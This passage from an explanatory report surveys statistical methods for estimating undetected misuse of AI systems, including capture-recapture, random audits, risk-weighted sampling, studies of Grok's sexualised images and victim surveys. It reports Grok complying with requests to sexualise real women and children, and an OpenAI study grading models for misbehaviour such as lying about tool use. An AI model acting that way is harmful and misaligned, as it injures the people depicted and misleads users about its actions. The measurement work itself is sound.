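Files that NCMEC's own staff examined are better evidence that AI-generated abuse images are not rare. From 2023 to 2025, the staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. So the companies' reports greatly overstated the amount of AI-related abuse by one measure and understated it by another. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders victimised with such images in 2024 and 2025. The 158,000 files are a small fraction of what NCMEC receives; companies sent it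 61.8 million files in 2025 alone. But its staff can label only what companies send, and a three-year total can't show how fast the number is growing.

The argument that the count mostly reflects detection is most convincing when someone can identify what changed, such as the new law on trafficking reports or Amazon's unreviewed scans. For the remaining AI-related reports, the argument is plausible, but a real rise in misuse could also explain them. Breaking a count down by who filed the reports is an easy way to look for changes in detection or reporting. In July 2025, one company's 78% share of the reports was already a good reason to ask what that company was doing.

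## The view that overlap between detectors reveals what all of them missed

Supporters of the first two views disagree about what a single count of caught cases means. Supporters of the third view think two counts are much more useful than one, provided someone can tell which cases are in both. When two detectors look for the same misusers, there are probably few left to find if they mostly catch the same people, but if they catch almost entirely different people, both probably missed many others.

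Capture-recapture is named after how biologists count animals. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they net some, mark them and put them back. Later they net a second batch and count how many are marked. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Researchers who apply the method to lists of people often call it multiple systems estimation.

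The idea predates its use on fish. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces it to John Graunt, who used something similar to estimate London's population in 1661. Quetelet recommended it for censuses in 1827 but gave it up after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions. Statisticians still argue about those assumptions. In 1999 Richard Cormack, who had advised some of the first British studies to estimate drug use this way, wrote that many medical applications "give estimates which are not scientifically justified by the underlying data".

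### Two lists of banned fraudsters

Suppose members of a fraud network use chatbots from two companies. Company A bans 400 members and company B bans 300, each without help from the other. When the companies compare their lists, they find 60 people on both.

1. Of the 300 people B caught, A had also caught 60, or 20%.
2. If B's 300 are typical of the network, A caught about 20% of the whole network.
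3. A caught 400 people, so the network has about 2,000 members.

In symbols, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the size of the whole population. The reasoning above amounts to m / n₂ = n₁ / N, which rearranges to:

N = n₁n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The companies banned 640 different people between them (400 + 300 − 60), so they missed an estimated 1,360. They can also use the overlap to estimate their detection probabilities, 20% for A and 15% for B, which neither could have worked out from its own records.

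This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when nobody is on both lists, because it then divides by zero. Statisticians often prefer a version that Douglas Chapman published in 1951:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 401 × 301 / 61 − 1 ≈ 1,978

With 60 matches, the correction makes little difference, and the 95% margin of error from chance is about 400 either way. With only six matches, the simple formula gives 20,000 and Chapman's gives about 17,200. A seventh match would lower Chapman's estimate to about 15,100, so one person can shift it by about 2,000.

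### What the estimate assumes

The population has to be closed, meaning that its members stay the same throughout. Suppose A made its bans in January and B in June, and new recruits replaced half of the network's 2,000 members in between. About 200 of the 400 members A banned would still be there for B to catch. B's 300 bans would include only about 30 of them, and the estimate would be 4,000, even though only 3,000 people had ever belonged to the network.

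The companies also have to recognise the same person on both lists. If half of the 60 people used a different email address with each company, matching by email would find only 30 of them, and the estimate would again double to 4,000. False matches have the opposite effect, making the hidden population look smaller than it is. Accurate matching may be the hardest requirement for AI companies to meet, since misusers have good reasons to disguise who they are.

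At least one of the lists should give everyone in the population the same chance of appearing on it. If A catches 20% of every kind of fraudster, then about 20% of B's list will also be on A's, even if B catches only careless ones. But careless fraudsters are probably easier for both companies to catch, which would make the estimate too low. In one of Binette and Steorts's theoretical examples, the estimate is five-ninths of the true number.

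Some misusers have no chance of appearing on any company's ban list. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. The reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with an operation against Japan's prime minister after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and that the wider campaign used AI models on local machines. No AI company can ban someone from a model that runs on their own computer, so an estimate based on companies' ban lists leaves such people out.

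Finally, the lists have to be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. The estimate can depend heavily on this assumption. *On the Population Size Estimation from Dual-record System* (2015) uses two surveys of people who inject drugs in Victoria, Canada. It estimates that there are about 3,300 such people if the surveys are independent, but only about 600 if people who took part once tended to avoid the second survey.

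### Adding a third list

With three lists, researchers can partly measure how far two of them depend on each other. Suppose a bank has also blocked 210 members of the fraud network. The two companies' lists are the same as before, but each person now falls into one of eight groups:

| | On the bank's list | Not on the bank's list |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by A and B | 20 | 40 |
| Caught by A only | 40 | 300 |
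| Caught by B only | 30 | 210 |
| Caught by neither A nor B | 120 | ? |

The bank's list includes 120 people whom both companies missed, so it can test the two-list formula. Of the bank's 210 people, A caught 60, B caught 50, and 20 were on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 20 = 150, which is too low, evidently because A and B tend to catch the same people.

The odds ratio measures this tendency. It is the number caught by both times the number caught by neither, divided by the product of the numbers caught by only one. For people on the bank's list it is (20 × 120) / (40 × 30) = 2, whereas independent lists would give 1. If the ratio is also 2 for people who are not on the bank's list, the number missing from all three lists is 2 × 300 × 210 / 40 = 3,150. The network would then have 3,910 members, nearly twice the two-list estimate.

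Log-linear models extend this to any number of lists. They treat the logarithm of the number of people in each group as a sum of terms. One term sets the overall level, each list has a term for how many people are on it, and each pair of lists can have a term for how strongly being on one is associated with being on the other. The researcher fits these terms to the visible groups and uses them to calculate the size of the group that is on no list. Two lists produce only three visible groups, too few to estimate a term for the pair. Three lists produce seven, which is just enough to estimate a term for each of the three pairs.

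A weaker assumption can replace independence. In the example, the assumption is that A's and B's catches are as strongly associated among people the bank missed as among people it caught. This is more plausible than full independence, but data on caught people cannot confirm it. Binette and Steorts quote another group of statisticians, who write that the link between the visible groups and the invisible one "can neither be learned from data nor tested".

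### Victims of modern slavery

The British government used a log-linear model to estimate how many victims of modern slavery there were in the country in 2013. Police, local authorities, charities, government bodies and members of the public had reported 2,744 potential victims, only 221 of whom were reported by more than one source. The statistician Bernard Silverman estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000, which would mean that roughly a quarter of victims had been reported. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

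The official range was probably too narrow. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, later reported that a few of the models he could have used produce quite different totals, and that a different selection method might choose one of them. When Binette and Steorts made a published threshold for including a pair of lists in the model very slightly stricter, the range widened from 10,000–15,000 victims to 10,000–30,000 on the same data.

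Nobody knows the true number of victims, so Binette and Steorts could test the models only partially, by having them estimate the known size of a single list. For example, the local authorities' list had 94 people, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. Binette and Steorts gave the models only the data on those 40 people and checked how close the estimates came to 94. They repeated this with other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. Excluding one list with no overlap data, the typical estimate was between 16% and 41% too low, depending on the method. The best method's 95% ranges contained the list's true size about nine times in ten, and the worst method's about six times in ten.

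That is encouraging for such small lists, some of which had only three people in the overlap. But the test can use only people whom at least one organisation found, and victims nobody found may be quite different from them.

Lists in this field often have little overlap. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) develops methods for lists that share few people or none. Researchers still use capture-recapture because ordinary surveys often can't reach the victims. For the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, the research firm Abt Global compared ways to estimate human trafficking and named capture-recapture the preferred method.

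### One list with repeat captures

A single list can be enough if some people appear on it more than once. Anne Chao, a statistician, devised a formula for the smallest number of people the list is likely to have missed. It uses f₁, the number of people caught exactly once, and f₂, the number caught exactly twice:

unseen people ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose a company can recognise banned users when they return, and it has banned 200 people once, 40 twice and 10 three or more times. The formula gives at least 200² / (2 × 40) = 500 misusers who were never caught. Adding the 250 who were caught makes at least 750 in total, so the company has caught at most a third of them.

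The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events happen. If N people all face the same risk of being caught and are caught λ times on average, then about Ne^(−λ) people are never caught, Nλe^(−λ) are caught once and Nλ²e^(−λ)/2 are caught twice. The number never caught is therefore the square of the number caught once, divided by twice the number caught twice. If some people are harder to catch than others, the true number never caught is larger than the formula gives, so the formula gives a lower bound.

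Epidemiologists have applied the same idea to drug treatment records. Böhning and van der Heijden (2009), in *A Covariate Adjustment for Zero-Truncated Approaches*, use a list of drug users in Bangkok who contacted treatment centres, some of them repeatedly. *Population size estimation based upon ratios of recapture probabilities* (2011) gives the counts for methamphetamine users in the last quarter of 2001. The centres treated 3,345 users, 3,114 of them once and 163 twice. Chao's formula gives an estimate of at least 29,700 untreated users, so the centres reached at most about a tenth of all users.

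However, this may not be a lower bound, because someone who has just begun treatment may have little reason to begin again within three months. That would reduce the number of repeats and inflate the estimate. Arrests and bans cause the same problem if they make people stop or become more careful.

Criminologists have used arrests in this way since at least 1981, when *Estimating the Number of Criminals* (Greene and Stollmack) used arrest histories to estimate how many offenders there were, including those the police had not arrested. Much of the later work comes from Quebec. *Risks of Arrest Across Drug Markets* (Bouchard and Tremblay, 2005) used 35,297 drug arrests from 1997 to 1999 to estimate the odds of arrest for dealers and users of marijuana, cocaine, crack and heroin.

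*Estimating Risks of Arrest and Criminal Populations* (Bouchard, Morselli and colleagues, 2019) estimated how many people were at risk of arrest for offences involving amphetamine-type stimulants. The police had arrested 4,989 people for these offences. Based on the pattern of arrests and rearrests, an estimated 42,541 people were at risk, with an interval of 36,936 to 48,145, so about 12% of them had been arrested. The model adjusted for age, gender and year of first arrest, so it didn't have to assume that a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old were equally likely to be arrested.

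The interval is fairly narrow, at about 13% either way, but it doesn't cover errors in the definition of the offence. The arrests probably come from a dataset that three of the same researchers, Farabee, Morselli and Zhang, archived as *Estimating the Flow of Methamphetamine and Other Synthetic Drugs from Quebec, Canada* (2017). It covers adults arrested from 1999 to 2009, with a number for each person so that researchers can follow rearrests. Before 2006, police recorded methamphetamine and ecstasy under "Other Drugs", together with LSD and various prescription pills. The researchers included that whole category because they would otherwise have had too few arrests.

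Chartrand and Thibault-Vézina had even fewer repeats to work with in *The Québec Synthetic Drug Market*, a study for Quebec's provincial police. They wanted to estimate how many people made synthetic drugs, but in more than a decade prosecutors hadn't charged anyone twice for doing so, which left no basis for an estimate. They therefore widened the group to include couriers, financiers and chemical suppliers who appeared in police investigation files.

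A related formula then gave estimates of 770 people for 2006–2010 and 1,288 for 2008–2012. The periods share three of their five years, so a rise of two-thirds suggests the estimates are unstable. The wider group is also very different from the population they started with, since they thought no more than 30 people in Quebec had the skills to run a drug laboratory.

### What AI companies would need

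No AI company appears to have published how many of the actors it banned were also banned by another company. The nearest thing is a single case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), which linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) also reported the match.

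One known match is too few for an estimate. OpenAI had by then reported on more than 40 networks. If Anthropic had reported on 20 (an invented figure) and this was the only network both companies had reported, the simple formula would give a total of 800. A second match would cut that to 400. OpenAI also presented the case as a striking example of actors moving between models, not as a count of every match.

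To produce a real count, companies would first need identifiers that work across their platforms, such as email addresses, phone numbers, payment details or server addresses. In one case OpenAI describes, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Names for groups are less useful, because each organisation invents its own. Anthropic has internal labels for the actors it finds, and two security firms use the names UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388 for activity that OpenAI linked to a single cluster of accounts.

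They would also need to match these identifiers without revealing their users to each other. The two-list formula needs only three numbers, so neither company has to learn who is on the other's list. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity* (2017) combines capture-recapture with hashing. Plain hashes of email addresses offer weak protection, because anyone with a long list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Cryptographers have developed stronger protocols that reveal only how many entries two lists share.

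A common definition matters just as much. If 100 of company A's 400 bans were only for using the chatbot from an unsupported country and had nothing to do with the fraud network, the correct estimate would be 300 × 300 / 60 = 1,500 instead of 2,000. The companies would have to agree on the offence, the period and whether to count people or networks. Counting accounts would not work, since one operator can run thousands.

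Some of the channels already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, have agreed to share information about threats, which can include potential threat actors. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes this exchange but gives no count of matches. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still saw a need for clearer frameworks and legal or other protections to encourage sharing.

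Child safety teams have gone further through a programme called Lantern, in which technology and financial companies exchange web addresses, hashes, account details and other signs of child sexual exploitation. Every entry must have at least one tag from a shared list of categories. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals shared that year, including 32,729 keywords and AI prompts but only 6,941 pieces of account information. Companies reported using these signals to act against 31,504 accounts.

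Those 31,504 accounts can't serve as the overlap in a capture-recapture estimate, because one company's discovery led to another's. In one case, Meta shared signals about an abuse network, and the payments company Block then found and closed 18 Cash App accounts that it would otherwise have struggled to detect. Companies could avoid this problem by recording whether they had already banned each person before receiving a signal about them, and counting only those earlier bans as overlap.

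## The view that only a random sample gives a rate

Supporters of the first three views try to infer missed cases from caught ones. Supporters of the fourth instead have someone check each item in a random sample of everything on the platform. Apart from luck, missed cases make up the same share of the sample as of the platform, so nobody has to guess the detection probability.

On the hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 accounts and 2,000 misusers, the classifier flagged 600 of the misusers and 998 innocent accounts. A researcher who checks 20,000 randomly chosen accounts there should find about 40 misusers, 12 that the classifier flagged and 28 that it missed. Forty in 20,000 is 0.2%, which gives an estimate of 2,000 misusers on the whole platform, with a sampling error of about 600 either way. A platform with 12,204 misusers could also have 1,598 flags, but a sample of the same size would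 contain about 244 misusers, so the researcher could easily tell the two platforms apart.

Random sampling works only if every item could have entered the sample and the person checking it can recognise misuse. Tax authorities know from long experience how hard the checking can be.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks most returns for audit because something about them looks wrong. Those audits can't show how much tax people fail to pay overall, just as a ban count can't show how many people misuse a chatbot. So the IRS also audits a random sample of individual returns. It groups returns by income, self-employment and similar features, then picks at random within each group.

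*Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the results for tax years 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers owed about $3.3 trillion a year and paid about 85% of it voluntarily and on time. The remaining $496 billion is the "gross tax gap". It includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, because the IRS often can't tell them apart.

The auditors found only part of the income that individuals underreported. Their findings scaled up to a gap of $145 billion a year, which the IRS raised to $278 billion because some examiners find much more than others. Using a technique called detection controlled estimation, the IRS compares examiners who have each audited at least 15 or so returns with the same kind of income. It then estimates what the best of them would have found on everyone's returns. For sole proprietors, the adjustment raises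 the gap from $34 billion to $80 billion.

So nearly half of the estimate for individual underreporting is money that no auditor found. IRS officials told GAO they don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. It is too small if every examiner misses some kinds of evasion, and it may be too large if examiners object to things that were correct. The IRS can't settle this by auditing the same taxpayer twice. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and ordinary examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different problems.

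A tax examiner can ask for receipts and bank statements, but someone reviewing chatbot conversations usually has only the text. A request for a warm message to a lonely widower could come from his nephew or from a romance scammer, and the conversation may look the same either way. A random sample of conversations therefore gives only the prevalence of recognisable misuse, which may be well below the prevalence of all misuse.

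Random audits are also slow and expensive. The IRS sampled about 45,000 returns for 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2015, and about 4,000 for 2021. It published the 2014–2016 estimate in October 2022. Its latest projection, a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, still relies on the audits from 2014 to 2016, as Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The update due in autumn 2025 is late, and the agency's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are.

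To get more out of fewer audits, the IRS now uses AI models to score returns before it draws the sample. For 2021 it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups based on these scores. Every return had some chance of selection, so these 1,500 can support an estimate for all taxpayers. The IRS picked another 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax bill a lot, which makes them more like an ordinary list of suspicious returns.

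Estimates of deliberate tax evasion still have a wide range even when random audits are available. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) combines fraud cases, the tax gap and estimates of the hidden economy, and puts annual losses at $116 billion to $304 billion.

### What social media companies sample

Meta and YouTube use random samples to estimate how much rule-breaking content their users see. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes how the company samples views on Facebook and Instagram, has people label the content, and estimates what share of all views were of violating content. Two people may label the same item, and a third breaks ties. The samples leave out private messages.

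Meta counts views because a post does more damage when more people see it. Counting views makes little sense for a chatbot, since only one person sees most conversations. Meta's measure of fake accounts, which samples accounts active in the past month and labels each as fake or real, is closer to what an AI company would need.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. YouTube introduced the metric in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, which reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier. YouTube attributed much of the drop to machine learning.

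That fall could reflect better enforcement rather than fewer attempts to post banned videos, because the metric covers only what viewers saw before YouTube removed it. A chatbot company could likewise report the share of conversations in which its model gave harmful help. That share would drop if the model refused more often, even if just as many people asked. It would also change if the company changed its rules. Google's *Views* warns that YouTube's rate will rise if it bans a new type of content.

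Google, which owns YouTube, paid the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains that a classifier first scores videos by how likely they are to break the rules. YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, plus a fifth for videos without a score, and samples each band separately. In Barnett's example, which uses a realistic sample of 4,000 views a day, the lowest-risk band has 80% of all views but about half of the sample. The highest-risk band has 1% of views and 6% of the sample.

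The true rate in the example is 0.2%, and an estimate from one day is typically off by 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would be off by about 0.071 points. Averaging over a quarter reduces the margin of error to roughly 0.01 points. YouTube reported the same margin, and its quarterly rates from early 2020 to early 2021 were between 0.17% and 0.20%.

Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and the arithmetic supports him. But he had no access to YouTube's data or code, and he did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. His endorsement therefore applies to the design of the sample and not to the published rate. The margin of error is similarly limited, because it covers bad luck in the draw but not reviewers who consistently misjudge a certain kind of video. (Barnett's own conclusion gives the rate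 as about 0.01%, when his table has 0.18%. He may have copied the margin of error by mistake.)

### Counting Grok's sexualised images

Outsiders can rarely sample what people do with a chatbot, because the conversations are private. Grok is an exception because it posts replies from a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Several groups then tried to measure how many such images it had made.

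The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised and 101 of those as likely to show children. Each sampled image represented about 231 images on X, so CCDH estimated a total of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 likely to show children.

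Both totals have more digits than the sample justifies. The first has a margin of sampling error of only about 31,000 either way, or 1%. The second is less certain because it comes from only 101 images. A count of rare items varies from sample to sample by about its square root, here 10, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far each way, from roughly 82 to 122. Multiplying by 231 gives between 19,000 and 28,000 images of children.

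Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate estimate for The New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find women and one to classify the image as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026), of the European nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images for *Grok Unleashed* and used Google's Gemini to describe the people in them.

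| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 11 days from 29 December | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images checked | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

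The gap between 3.0 million and 1.8 million is far too big to be chance, but its sources can be roughly traced. The different dates explain very little. Grok made about 4.4 million images in the newspaper's nine days, and 65% of those would still be about 2.9 million. Counting only women explains more. In Bouchaud's collection, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, and the same share here would bring the figure down to 2.3 million. The remaining half a million or so probably reflects how each group defined a sexual image and how well its tools applied that definition. Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative.

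According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH used a broad definition that included photorealistic images of people in swimwear or underwear, as well as sexual positions and fluids. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok had invented. Its 3.0 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of sexualised images by its own definition, but not of images made without the subject's consent. Accounts of the labelling differ. Engadget reports that an AI tool did it, while a CCDH spokesperson told SW Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed". Both would be true if people checked the tool's labels.

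Bouchaud was right not to estimate the total. The collection was not filtered by content, but the report describes it as "not exhaustive" and does not give each image's probability of selection. Most of the dates the collection covers also fall before the surge, and Grok made only 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December.

The figures on children are particularly easy to misread. Gemini classified 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, in any clothing. A manual search of these found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the collection. Treating the 2% as the rate of sexualised images of children and applying it to 4.6 million images would give 92,000, about four times CCDH's estimate.

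A share measured in one week may also not apply to the next. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, after X limited the feature to paying users.

The most detailed measurement came later and used a much narrower definition. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations with a Grok-made image they could still view. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of those flagged, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Leaving out 57 requests in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of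 themselves lowers the rate to 2.94%. The 1,526 cases are 0.07% of all the Grok conversations collected, since people mostly use Grok for other things.

The range from 2.94% to 3.05% looks very precise, but it reflects only that one choice about consent. Other uncertainties are larger:

- Another 1,436 conversations had images that the researchers couldn't retrieve, possibly because users or X had deleted them. If none of these were cases, the rate would be 2.96%, and if all of them were, it would be 5.75%. Deleted images seem more likely than others to have been abusive, so the truth is probably above the bottom of that range.
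- Nine users accounted for about a fifth of the cases. Had those nine been inactive, the rate would have been about 2.4%. The usual formula for the margin of error treats each conversation as a separate draw, so it understates how much such a rate can vary.
- The sample was only approximately random. The researchers' accounts visited Grok's replies page at random times and took the 20 or so latest conversations. When Grok was busy, each conversation stayed among the latest 20 for less time and had a smaller chance of selection. If abuse was more common at busy times, the estimate is too low.

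This doesn't affect the main finding that Grok was still regularly producing such images weeks after X said it had stopped them. But 1,436 missing items can make a rate uncertain by a factor of nearly two, even in a random sample of 50,000.

### How large a sample rare misuse needs

Sexualised images were common enough on X for a sample of 20,000 to include thousands. Most serious misuse is probably much rarer, so measuring its rate would take a much larger sample.

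A company that checks 10,000 random conversations and finds no misuse has not shown that there is none. If p is the true rate, the chance of drawing 10,000 innocent conversations in a row is:

(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the company can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.03%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. On a hypothetical service with a billion conversations a week, 0.03% would be 300,000 conversations. Meta has this problem with its rarest violations, so it publishes only an upper limit for them.

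Measuring a rare rate takes many more conversations than putting a ceiling on it. For a 95% margin of error of 20% of the rate itself, the sample size n has to satisfy:

n ≈ (1.96 / 0.2)² / p ≈ 96 / p

In other words, the researcher needs about 96 hits, however long it takes to find them.

| True rate | Conversations to check |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 |
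| 1 in 100,000 | 9.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 96 million |

The size of the platform makes almost no difference unless the sample is a large part of it. At a minute per conversation, labeling 9.6 million would take 80 people a year. A language model could do it in days. But if it wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in a thousand, the 9,600 false hits would far outnumber the 96 real ones.

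### Sampling more heavily where misuse is likely

A company can reduce the cost by sampling suspicious items more often and then giving each one less weight in the estimate. YouTube's bands are a simple version of this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run daily for more than a year.

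1. Existing safety models give each item a risk score. New items without a score get a typical one, so that they can still enter the sample.
2. The system draws items at random, with a chance proportional to the item's views that day multiplied by its risk score.
3. A language model labels each drawn item as violating or not. The risk score plays no part in the label.
4. The system weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much.

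Pinterest wants the share of views that went to violating content. Because views appear both in that goal and in the chance of selection, they cancel out, and (leaving aside a tiny constant that keeps every chance above zero) the estimate reduces to:

prevalence = sum of (1 / score) for violating items ÷ sum of (1 / score) for all sampled items

An item with a score of 0.8 counts as 1.25 items, and one with a score of 0.01 counts as 100. A bad risk model makes the estimate noisier but not biased, because the weights still correct for it on average.

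For three types of violation, this method found between 6 and 11 times as many violating items per label as sampling by views alone. Finding more violations normally narrows the margin of error, but only up to a point. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the risk scores cut the width of the 95% interval by 46%, and squaring the scores cut it by about another 15%. Raising them to the fourth power made the interval nearly three times as wide as using the plain scores. The sample then gave only about as much information as 100 ordinary draws, because a few low-scoring items carried nearly all the weight in the estimate.

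Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues report that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users. That is a problem for the first view, at least for anyone using complaints to track the trend in violations.

They also warn that a few heavily weighted items can dominate an estimate when violations are rare. In a simpler example with two layers, a chatbot company has 100 million conversations, and its classifier rates 1% of them as high-risk. The company checks 10,000 random conversations from the high-risk layer and 10,000 from the rest.

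| | High-risk layer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 99 million |
| Checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hits | 200 | 1 |
| Conversations each hit stands for | 100 | 9,900 |
| Estimated cases | 20,000 | 9,900 |

The estimated total is 29,900 cases, or about 0.03% of conversations, and a third of it comes from one hit. The estimate would have been 20,000 if the company had drawn an innocent conversation instead, and 39,800 with one more hit. The 95% interval for the number of cases outside the high-risk layer runs from about 250 to 55,000, so the total is still very uncertain despite the 200 hits in the high-risk layer.

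The company would get a more accurate estimate by moving more of its 20,000 checks to the low-risk layer. The most accurate split puts about 17,500 there and 2,500 in the high-risk layer, which cuts the typical error from 33% of the estimate to 27%, compared with 41% for a simple random sample. The gain is modest because the classifier has already found the easy cases. The conversations of people who have learned to get past it are among the other 99 million, and they make up most of the undetected misuse.

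### Whether public chats can stand in for private ones

Only the company can draw a random sample of its private conversations. Outside researchers have to rely on conversations that people have agreed to publish, and OpenAI has tested how misleading these are.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the five, graded all the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with rates from at least about 200,000 private conversations for each model.

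Predictions from the public chats were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The rates themselves ranged over four orders of magnitude, so an outsider could still tell common failures from rare ones, but a predicted rate of 0.01% might really be 0.001% or 0.1%. For the six categories most closely tied to AI agents, such as lying about the use of tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Few people used chatbots as agents when WildChat's creators collected the conversations.

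The test measures how models behave, not how people misuse them. It counts a failure when a model invents a fact for an honest user, but not when a model refuses a request for malware. Some categories, such as help with violent crime, depend on both, because a user has to ask for the help or steer the conversation towards it. Sheahan and Carroll did not compare how often people made harmful requests in the two sets. OpenAI could do so by running the same classifier over the users' messages in each. The difference might well be larger than threefold, because WildChat's users knew that their conversations would become public, which gave anyone planning a fraud good reason to go elsewhere.

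## The view that people have to be asked

Researchers can take a random sample of conversations only where a platform's owner allows it or where the AI posts in public, as Grok does. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate with software on their own laptop leaves nothing in any company's logs. But that person knows what they did, and the classmate may know too, so supporters of the fifth view want researchers to survey both people who misuse AI and their victims.

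A survey can cover misuse of any AI system, including unmonitored ones, and harm that victims never reported. The researcher also knows how many people answered, so the results can be expressed as a rate. But their accuracy depends on respondents noticing the misuse, remembering it and answering truthfully.

### What crime surveys find

The American household survey of crime victims began in the early 1970s, about four decades after police started sending their figures to the FBI. Pepper and Petrie's *Overview*, which introduces a National Research Council report on measuring crime, describes the victim survey alongside self-report surveys, which criminologists use to study subjects such as delinquency.

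Rates of reporting to the police vary as widely among property crimes as among violent crimes. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) finds that victims reported 30.5% of property crimes overall, with rates of 75% for car thefts, 41% for burglaries and 25% for other thefts.

The percentages for violent crime are less certain than they look. The share of robberies reported to the police apparently rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. Both changes are statistically significant, but it is hard to believe that victims' habits changed so much in a year. The 2024 figures come from only half the usual sample, because the other half was testing the new questionnaire, and few people in any sample have been robbed. Anyone scaling up police records would estimate 2.2 rapes and sexual assaults for each one reported using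 the 2023 rate, but 4.2 using the 2024 rate.

The wording of the questions also affects the estimates. For 2024, the old questionnaire gave an estimate of about 561,000 rapes and sexual assaults, while the new one gave about 911,000 for the same population, according to Truman and Tapp. For robbery the two estimates were almost identical, at 642,000 and 626,000. Some of the difference for rape may be due to chance, but it fits a wider pattern. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, finds that the new questionnaire generally added most to the crimes that people seldom report to the police. So victim surveys also miss some crimes, and the gap is probably largest for the crimes that people least like to talk about.

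### Letting chance hide the answer

People who have done something wrong have more reason to lie about it than victims do. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to let them answer without revealing whether they had done it. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) quotes his view that many people evade questions out of modesty, fear of seeming bigoted, or just "a reluctance to confide secrets to strangers".

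His method, randomized response, works like this:

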